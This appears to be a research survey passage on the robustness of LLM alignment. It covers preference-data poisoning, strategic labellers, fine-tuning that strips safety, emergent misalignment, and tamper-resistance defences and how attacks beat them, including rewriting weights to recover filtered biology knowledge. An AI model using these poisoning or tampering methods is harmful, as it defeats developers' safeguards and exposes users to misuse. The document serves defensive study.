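It matters whether labels are falsified before or after the privacy noise is added, because the learner has to reverse that noise. Suppose the flip rate e is 0.25, so the noise halves every difference from 50–50 and the learner doubles it again. If users lie before their devices add noise, the noise also halves the effect of the lies, and doubling restores it. If an attacker changes labels after the noise, or tampers with a device so that it sends false labels directly, the noise doesn't reduce the effect, so doubling makes it twice as large. Bad labels that could shift a win probability by 5 percentage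 points in the first case could shift it by 10 in the second. Stronger privacy gives an attacker who acts after the noise more influence. With the 38% flip rate in Weng and colleagues' experiments, the shift in the second case would be about 20 points.

The same formulas apply offline and online, except that online the logarithmic factors are slightly larger, n counts rounds of training, and K has a different meaning. K depends offline on how well the reference model's answers cover those of the target policy, and online on whether any single distribution could cover the answers of all the candidate policies. Fresh data can remove the need for a good initial dataset, but it doesn't remove α if the same share of the new labels is false. With a million candidate policies and c at 2, the first term inside the brackets is about 0.023 after 100,000 comparisons and 0.0023 after ten million. An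 α of 0.05 adds at least 0.05 in both cases.

This bound is proportional to α even when coverage is limited, an apparent improvement on Mandal and colleagues' result, but it assumes a weaker attacker. Every label has the same chance of being replaced, so the attacker can't concentrate false labels on one subject, and no pair's win probability can move by more than α. Weng and colleagues' proof for corrupted labels also uses a squared loss, which stays bounded however surprising a label is. It is an open question whether the logarithmic loss used in DPO and most reward models has a similar guarantee.

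### What poisoning has achieved in experiments

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. One type of attack was meant to make a model promote a company or political subject in circumstances the attacker chose. With 3% of the preference data altered, the average increase in mentions of the promoted subject ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Most models behaved almost normally the rest of the time, so an ordinary test would probably miss the change.

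Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The larger of the two Yi models, however, was more resistant than the smaller one. For Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point of altered data multiplied mentions of one company by about four.

The other aim was to make answers worse in one respect. Altering 5% of the data lowered a reward model's score for helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, and lowered scores for honesty by at most 12 points. Fu and colleagues also compared training losses on Llama-2-7B. rDPO barely reduced the average damage, from 30.0 points with DPO to 28.6. IPO, which uses a squared loss, reduced it to 22.7, but the IPO model also behaved less normally when the attack was inactive.

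These attackers could edit records in the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only a normal user's access, who can send prompts and press the feedback buttons. They trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were malicious.

| Aim | Harmful choice before (%) | Harmful choice after (%) | Open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
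| False facts about an invented animal | 5 | 51–65 | Little effect |
| False financial news | 34 | 81 | Little effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53 | 60% insecure |

The first three columns cover multiple-choice questions, where the model only picks between a good option and a bad one. The false claims mostly disappeared in open-ended answers, with only 16% containing them even when 5,000 of the dataset's 10,000 examples were malicious. Insecure code is more serious because it also appeared in open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it has already learned.

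The paper describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the effect was only about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. The experiments used small open models and no filtering, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. The experiments do show that a model's scores on general tests can stay almost unchanged while its behaviour on one subject gets much worse.

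Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Coverage probably explains the apparent conflict with theorems in which harm depends on the share α. The ordinary examples contained almost nothing about the targeted claim, so nearly all the relevant feedback was malicious whatever the overall share. Adding ordinary feedback on other subjects therefore gives little protection. Honest feedback on the same subject should help more, though they didn't test that.

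### Labellers who want the model to share their taste

A strategic labeller gives false labels to steer the model toward their own preferences, not to break it. Suppose one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest and the developer adds up their rewards, A wins by 1 to 0.75. The first labeller can do better by labelling as if their reward were accuracy minus warmth. The reported totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer trains the model to give B. The first labeller's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

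This example comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also prove that with some existing methods, one strategic labeller among many can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The defences against random flips and chosen corruption don't fit this problem, because the false labels follow a consistent set of preferences that a real person could hold. A filter that removed them would also remove labels from sincere people with unusual tastes.

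A method is strategyproof if no labeller can expect a better result by lying, whatever the others report. This guarantee covers only incentives, so it doesn't protect against honest mistakes or an attacker who wants the model to fail for everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that with three or more options, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or ignore all but two fixed options. In the first case, that voter's favourite can be terrible for everyone else, and in the second, both options can be bad.

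Extra assumptions make a compromise possible. If the developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently, the method can use the *median* of the labellers' weights for each quality instead of the average. Suppose three people give warmth weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The median is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if the third person claims a weight of 9, while the average would jump from 0.47 to 3.17. The third person could move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.4, which would lower it when they want it higher.

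The developer doesn't know these weights exactly, so the full method estimates them separately for each labeller and chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, of order √(d/n) for d features and n labels per person. This bound requires each person's comparisons to cover every policy that a lie could produce, including bad ones. The lost average reward, leaving out coverage and logarithms, is at most of order

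√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and its proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows, which doesn't always happen. If two thirds of people don't care about warmth and the rest care a great deal, the median weight is always zero. The method stops people from exaggerating strong preferences, but it also ignores real ones.

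Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a setting where the model picks between two options for each query and each person's preferences count only as a vote for one of them. This rule is exactly strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Exaggeration has no effect, and voting for the option you like less can't help you. Another strategyproof rule picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Both rules discard information about how much people care, and both require the developer to have already learned each person's reported preferences exactly. Real language models also choose among far more than two answers.

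Payment is another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, which can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each worker's weight over time, aiming to give honest workers more influence or pay. Cai and Li's attention filter from the previous section wouldn't be enough, because a strategic user could judge carefully on most subjects and lie on one.

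There is little evidence about how often labellers deliberately give false labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats labellers as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Most paid annotators probably know little about how it does this and have no stake in the result. Organised groups of users are a more plausible concern, since they can care a lot about how a chatbot describes a politician or a product.

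### How far the theorems are from real reward models

Most of these guarantees, like the theorems on adaptively collected data, assume that rewards are linear in fixed features. Developers usually train the whole reward model instead, as Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey. Chowdhury and colleagues extend their analysis to neural networks, but part of the error in their bound never vanishes. For their limited-coverage methods, Mandal and colleagues assume that the best achievable reward is a convex function of the reward's parameters, and they expect other reward functions to require new proofs. They ran only preliminary simulations in a simple grid world and left language models to future work.

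Even with frozen features, these bounds are loose in practice. The final layer of a typical 7-billion-parameter model represents an answer with 4,096 numbers. With constants set to one, the first term of Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound falls to 1 only with 4,096 labellers, and the second then falls to 1 only with about 69 billion labels from each labeller. Weng and colleagues do not assume linear rewards, but their K contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. If R is 5, that factor is about 22,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful even when only 1% of labels are false.

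Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, so the methods may work much better than the bounds guarantee. But nobody can use the bounds to work out how many false labels a commercial reward model would tolerate. The methods also need information that developers may not have. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm needs the corrupted share α as an input, and taking the median requires knowing who gave each label, which a pooled anonymous dataset doesn't record.

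The theory is more useful as a guide to what developers should check. Both the coverage conditions and Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that the overall share of false labels is a poor measure of the risk. A developer could count how many independent people judged each subject, limit how many labels each account contributes per subject, and have trusted annotators relabel a random sample from the subjects with the fewest judges. These steps wouldn't stop an attacker with many accounts, but they would make it harder for a few hundred labels to determine what a model learns about a subject.

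## Does alignment survive further fine-tuning?

Good labels protect a model only until someone trains it again. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that preference training changed, and many people can afford to do it.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. These companies keep the weights, so they can inspect the data, choose the training method, test the result and refuse to serve it. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can train a private copy. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and filters on inputs and outputs cannot constrain people who run the model themselves.

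In both settings, the damage may be accidental. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that harmless, widely used datasets also weakened models' safety, though less than harmful ones did. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, and 88.9% after training on harmful examples. Training on the same summaries barely affected a Gemma model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) likewise found that one popular instruction dataset severely weakened Qwen2.5's safety but had no obvious effect on Llama 3's.

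Ordinary forgetting, which also affects SFT and preference training, probably explains part of this. But safety behaviour seems unusually easy to lose, and researchers have proposed two main explanations.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The first explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Suppose it lowers the chance that a model starts to comply with a harmful request from 70% to 0.1%, but doesn't change how the model continues after the opening words. The model will look safe in tests, but fine-tuning only needs to reverse the change to the opening words to undo the safety training.

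Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and its unaligned base model at each position in harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They also forced the unaligned Llama-2 model to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so starting with a refusal was nearly enough to make an unaligned model look aligned.

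Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Standard training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People writing demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so the reward model never penalises them. This is a version of the coverage problem.

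Later work suggests that this shallowness can be reduced. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer, a staged version of DPO had an average suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong as standard DPO's. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as an answer goes on, at least when researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the state there. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even when its internal state distinguishes that answer from a harmless one.

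### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

The second explanation concerns the amount of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they resist moving away from their pretraining behaviour and return to it quickly when later training disturbs them.

Ji and colleagues' theorem treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data together. When a small new dataset is added, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they call the main limitation of their theory.

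To test for resistance, they saved copies of a model at three points during SFT and had each copy answer new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This is weaker evidence than 27 out of 27 might seem, because the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the two directions had different targets.

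To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones, and measured the models' behaviour directly. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended the theory to individual training examples.

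Elasticity is compatible with the advice to make alignment deeper. When Ji and colleagues say that more deeply aligned models rebound faster, they mean models trained on more alignment data. Qi, Panda and colleagues use "deeper" to mean that a model's alignment training affects later tokens.

The compression theory also leaves out the order of training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, gave a small Pythia model the same amount of training on a task at different points in a longer run. The model tended to relearn the task faster when that training came later in the run. A theory that pools all the data can't predict this, so the amount of data is probably only part of the explanation.

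### Narrow training, broad change

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice about everyday problems. A test that only checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests could miss this.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but affects some test questions much more than others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training, so the damage depends on the original model as well as on the new data. The misaligned models' scores showed some signs of correlation with the pretrained model's but usually differed from them,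 which suggests that the models were not simply returning to their pretraining behaviour.

Narrow training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which may be how the change spreads. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model learning the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned.

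### Protecting a hosted model

A company that runs the fine-tuning can change the loss. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed one that lets the model learn the customer's task but resists changes to the first five tokens. For the token at position t, the loss is

−(2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log(π(token) / π_aligned(token)))

where π_aligned is the model before the customer's training. Compared with ordinary SFT, this multiplies the training signal by 2σ(−β_t × log-ratio), which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the signal is down to 2% of its normal strength if the token is second to fifth, but is still 89% if it comes later.

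The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Task scores are on different scales.

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary loss (%) | Harmful answers, constrained loss (%) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
| Harmful behaviour behind a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
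| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

These improvements are large, and performance falls little except perhaps in maths. They also support the shallow-alignment account, because protecting five tokens preserved most of the safety behaviour. The method would probably help less against emergent misalignment, where the model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question that nobody expects it to refuse. It doesn't protect open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss. The main 2026 benchmarks concentrate on defences that developers build in before release, so this method has had less outside testing.

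A company can also mix safety examples into the customer's data and minimise

α × (loss on safety examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on the other examples)

Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a version of this before any customer training. Each of their 256 safety examples paired a harmful request with a refusal, and in about half of them the refusal came after the opening of a harmful answer. The other examples paired harmless instructions with the original model's answers. They set α to 0.2. When given the beginning of a harmful answer, the new model continued it harmfully in 3–5% of cases, compared with 42–57% for the original. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also lost less safety than the original in later harmless fine-tuning, but deliberate attacks still worked.

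Mixing is less reliable when the rest of the data rewards bad behaviour, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations of user feedback.

Screening customer data has limits too. *DataShield* removed the riskiest 20% of examples from ordinary instruction datasets. This reduced the damage, but some models still ended up much less safe than before fine-tuning. A deliberate attacker can also write harmless-looking data that passes a filter, so the company needs to test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the data.

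### Training against simulated attacks

Open weights need protection that is already in the model when the developer publishes it. Tampering attack resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), tries to provide this by rehearsing attacks during training. Its main version aims to keep a model ignorant of knowledge useful for building weapons:

1. Push the model's internal processing of the restricted text towards random noise, while preserving its processing of other text.
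2. Run a simulated fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model.
3. Update the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving its general ability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with varied attacks.

In outline, the objective is

loss on safety and general ability + λ × (penalty for what the simulated attack recovers)

TAR's developers tested it against 28 fine-tuning attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps. However, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of those attacks in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the official code and model and changing only the random seed. On WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that could be misused, TAR's model scored about 25% before the attacks, no better than guessing. With five seeds per attack, the highest-scoring run of each reached more than 60%, close to the score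 of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Small changes to ordinary training settings made the attacks more consistent. TAR's protection seems to depend partly on training becoming unstable in its first few steps. Fine-tuning on data that didn't contain the knowledge also restored most of the lost accuracy, so the knowledge was still in the model.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a published TAR model kept refusing harmful requests. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. TAR lowered the worst score after an attack by 0.12. But before any attack, the model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from not giving answers in the requested format. The safety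 comparison is somewhat unfair to TAR, since its developers reported only marginal success with refusals, but the loss of general ability is harder to excuse.

Other defences have similar problems. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen and found two strategies: some try to stop harmful training from working, while others let it work but try to make the model useless in the process. Under both strategies, the developer prepares for a limited attack, and an attacker can train for longer.

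Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen, not including TAR, on four models at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release. The smallest increase was only 0.022 on the StrongREJECT scale, but the average was 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

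The clearest exception was Zephyr-7B with a defence called VAA, which never exceeded 0.069. But the defended model started with 42.5% average accuracy on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. Each run used a single seed, and a longer attack might have succeeded.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, developers could change what the models learn in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this by removing documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents, and the strictest version removed every flagged document. Another version used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones for the later part of training. The training loss stayed the same, and filtering took less than 1% of the total compute.

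The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defences they compared. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training defences. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

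Filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped, but none of the models resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. Filtering also removes knowledge without teaching the model to refuse, so it offers little protection against harmful requests that need only common knowledge.

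Later work supports filtering pretraining data over removing knowledge after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, models pretrained without the relevant tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as models that had unlearned it after training. Models pretrained with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining on filtered data. At 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone.

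Rosati and colleagues challenged the original *Deep Ignorance* result by showing that learning speed depends on how a model's weights represent its function. For example, if a model's output is a × b × x, the weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 4, b = 0.25 give identical outputs. But a small gradient step changes the output about eight times as much with the second set of weights, because the effect of a step is proportional to a² + b². Different weights can also give identical outputs in large models, so an attacker can use little compute to rewrite the weights so that the model learns faster but gives the same answers.

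They trained the published models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, three times each:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The rewriting removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions and most of it on the others. At one point, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights were written, which goes too far. Their attack was short, used plain gradient descent and trained on questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used far more training on scientific text. Nobody seems to have tested a rewritten model against the longer attack. Still, the result shows that a difference in learning speed needn't come from missing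 knowledge, and the same test would be useful for DETER and token-level filtering.

### Why a defence can pass one test and fail the next

An attacker needs only one success, so average results can mislead. If an attack works in 30% of runs, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. TAR's headline figure was an average over its 28 attacks, and for biology, 20 of these used the same method and dataset with different settings.

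*TamperBench* instead searches for the attacker's best result. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, usually with 40 settings for each combination. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. Every model, including five with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as those with 8 billion.

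The limit on lost ability matters because a broken model can look harmful without being much use to an attacker. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend solely on the strength of the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short attack with little harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, it cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tested. *TamperTest* is meant to avoid this problem by measuring safety throughout the fine-tuning run and combining the results into one score.

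The wording of a test can change a model's score. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format but more than 45% when Qi, Wei and colleagues asked the same questions in the usual chat format. The next version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Attackers also don't have to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any training. A defence against fine-tuning can therefore work as designed and still leave the model easy to misuse.

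### What a guarantee would have to specify

Qi, Wei and colleagues compare durability claims with ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can ever open it.

Rosati and colleagues give a similar definition for models. For each attack A, let τ(A) be the number of training steps it needs to bring the loss on harmful data down to a chosen level. A guarantee of B steps is valid only if

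B ≤ the smallest τ(A) over all the attacks it covers

They also prove that measuring the information left in a released model can't provide such a guarantee by itself. In their example, the correct answer x is either 1 or −1, and the model's output is a × x. When a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. But one gradient step can move a to 1 and make every answer correct. A proof of durability would therefore have to limit both the information left in the model at release and how fast an attack can make progress.

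A useful guarantee would need to state:

- which weights the attacker can change, by what methods, and whether rewriting the model first or supplying information in the prompt counts
- what data the attacker has
- the total budget, including failed attempts and the search for good settings
- the level of harm that counts as success, and how much general ability the attacked model must keep
- the chance that an attack within those limits succeeds

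For example, a developer might claim that an attacker with 1,000 hours on one processor and no restricted data has at most a 5% chance of raising the model's score on a weapons-knowledge test above 40% while keeping 90% of its general ability. None of the defences described here comes with a proof of such a claim. Repeated attacks by independent teams can support one, but can't establish that it holds against attack methods nobody has tried.

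Even a valid guarantee has a limit, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can train a new model from scratch. The protection also does little if somebody else has published an equally capable model without it. Developers should therefore compare the resources needed to break a defence with those needed for the attacker's next best option, not only with those needed to attack the same model undefended.
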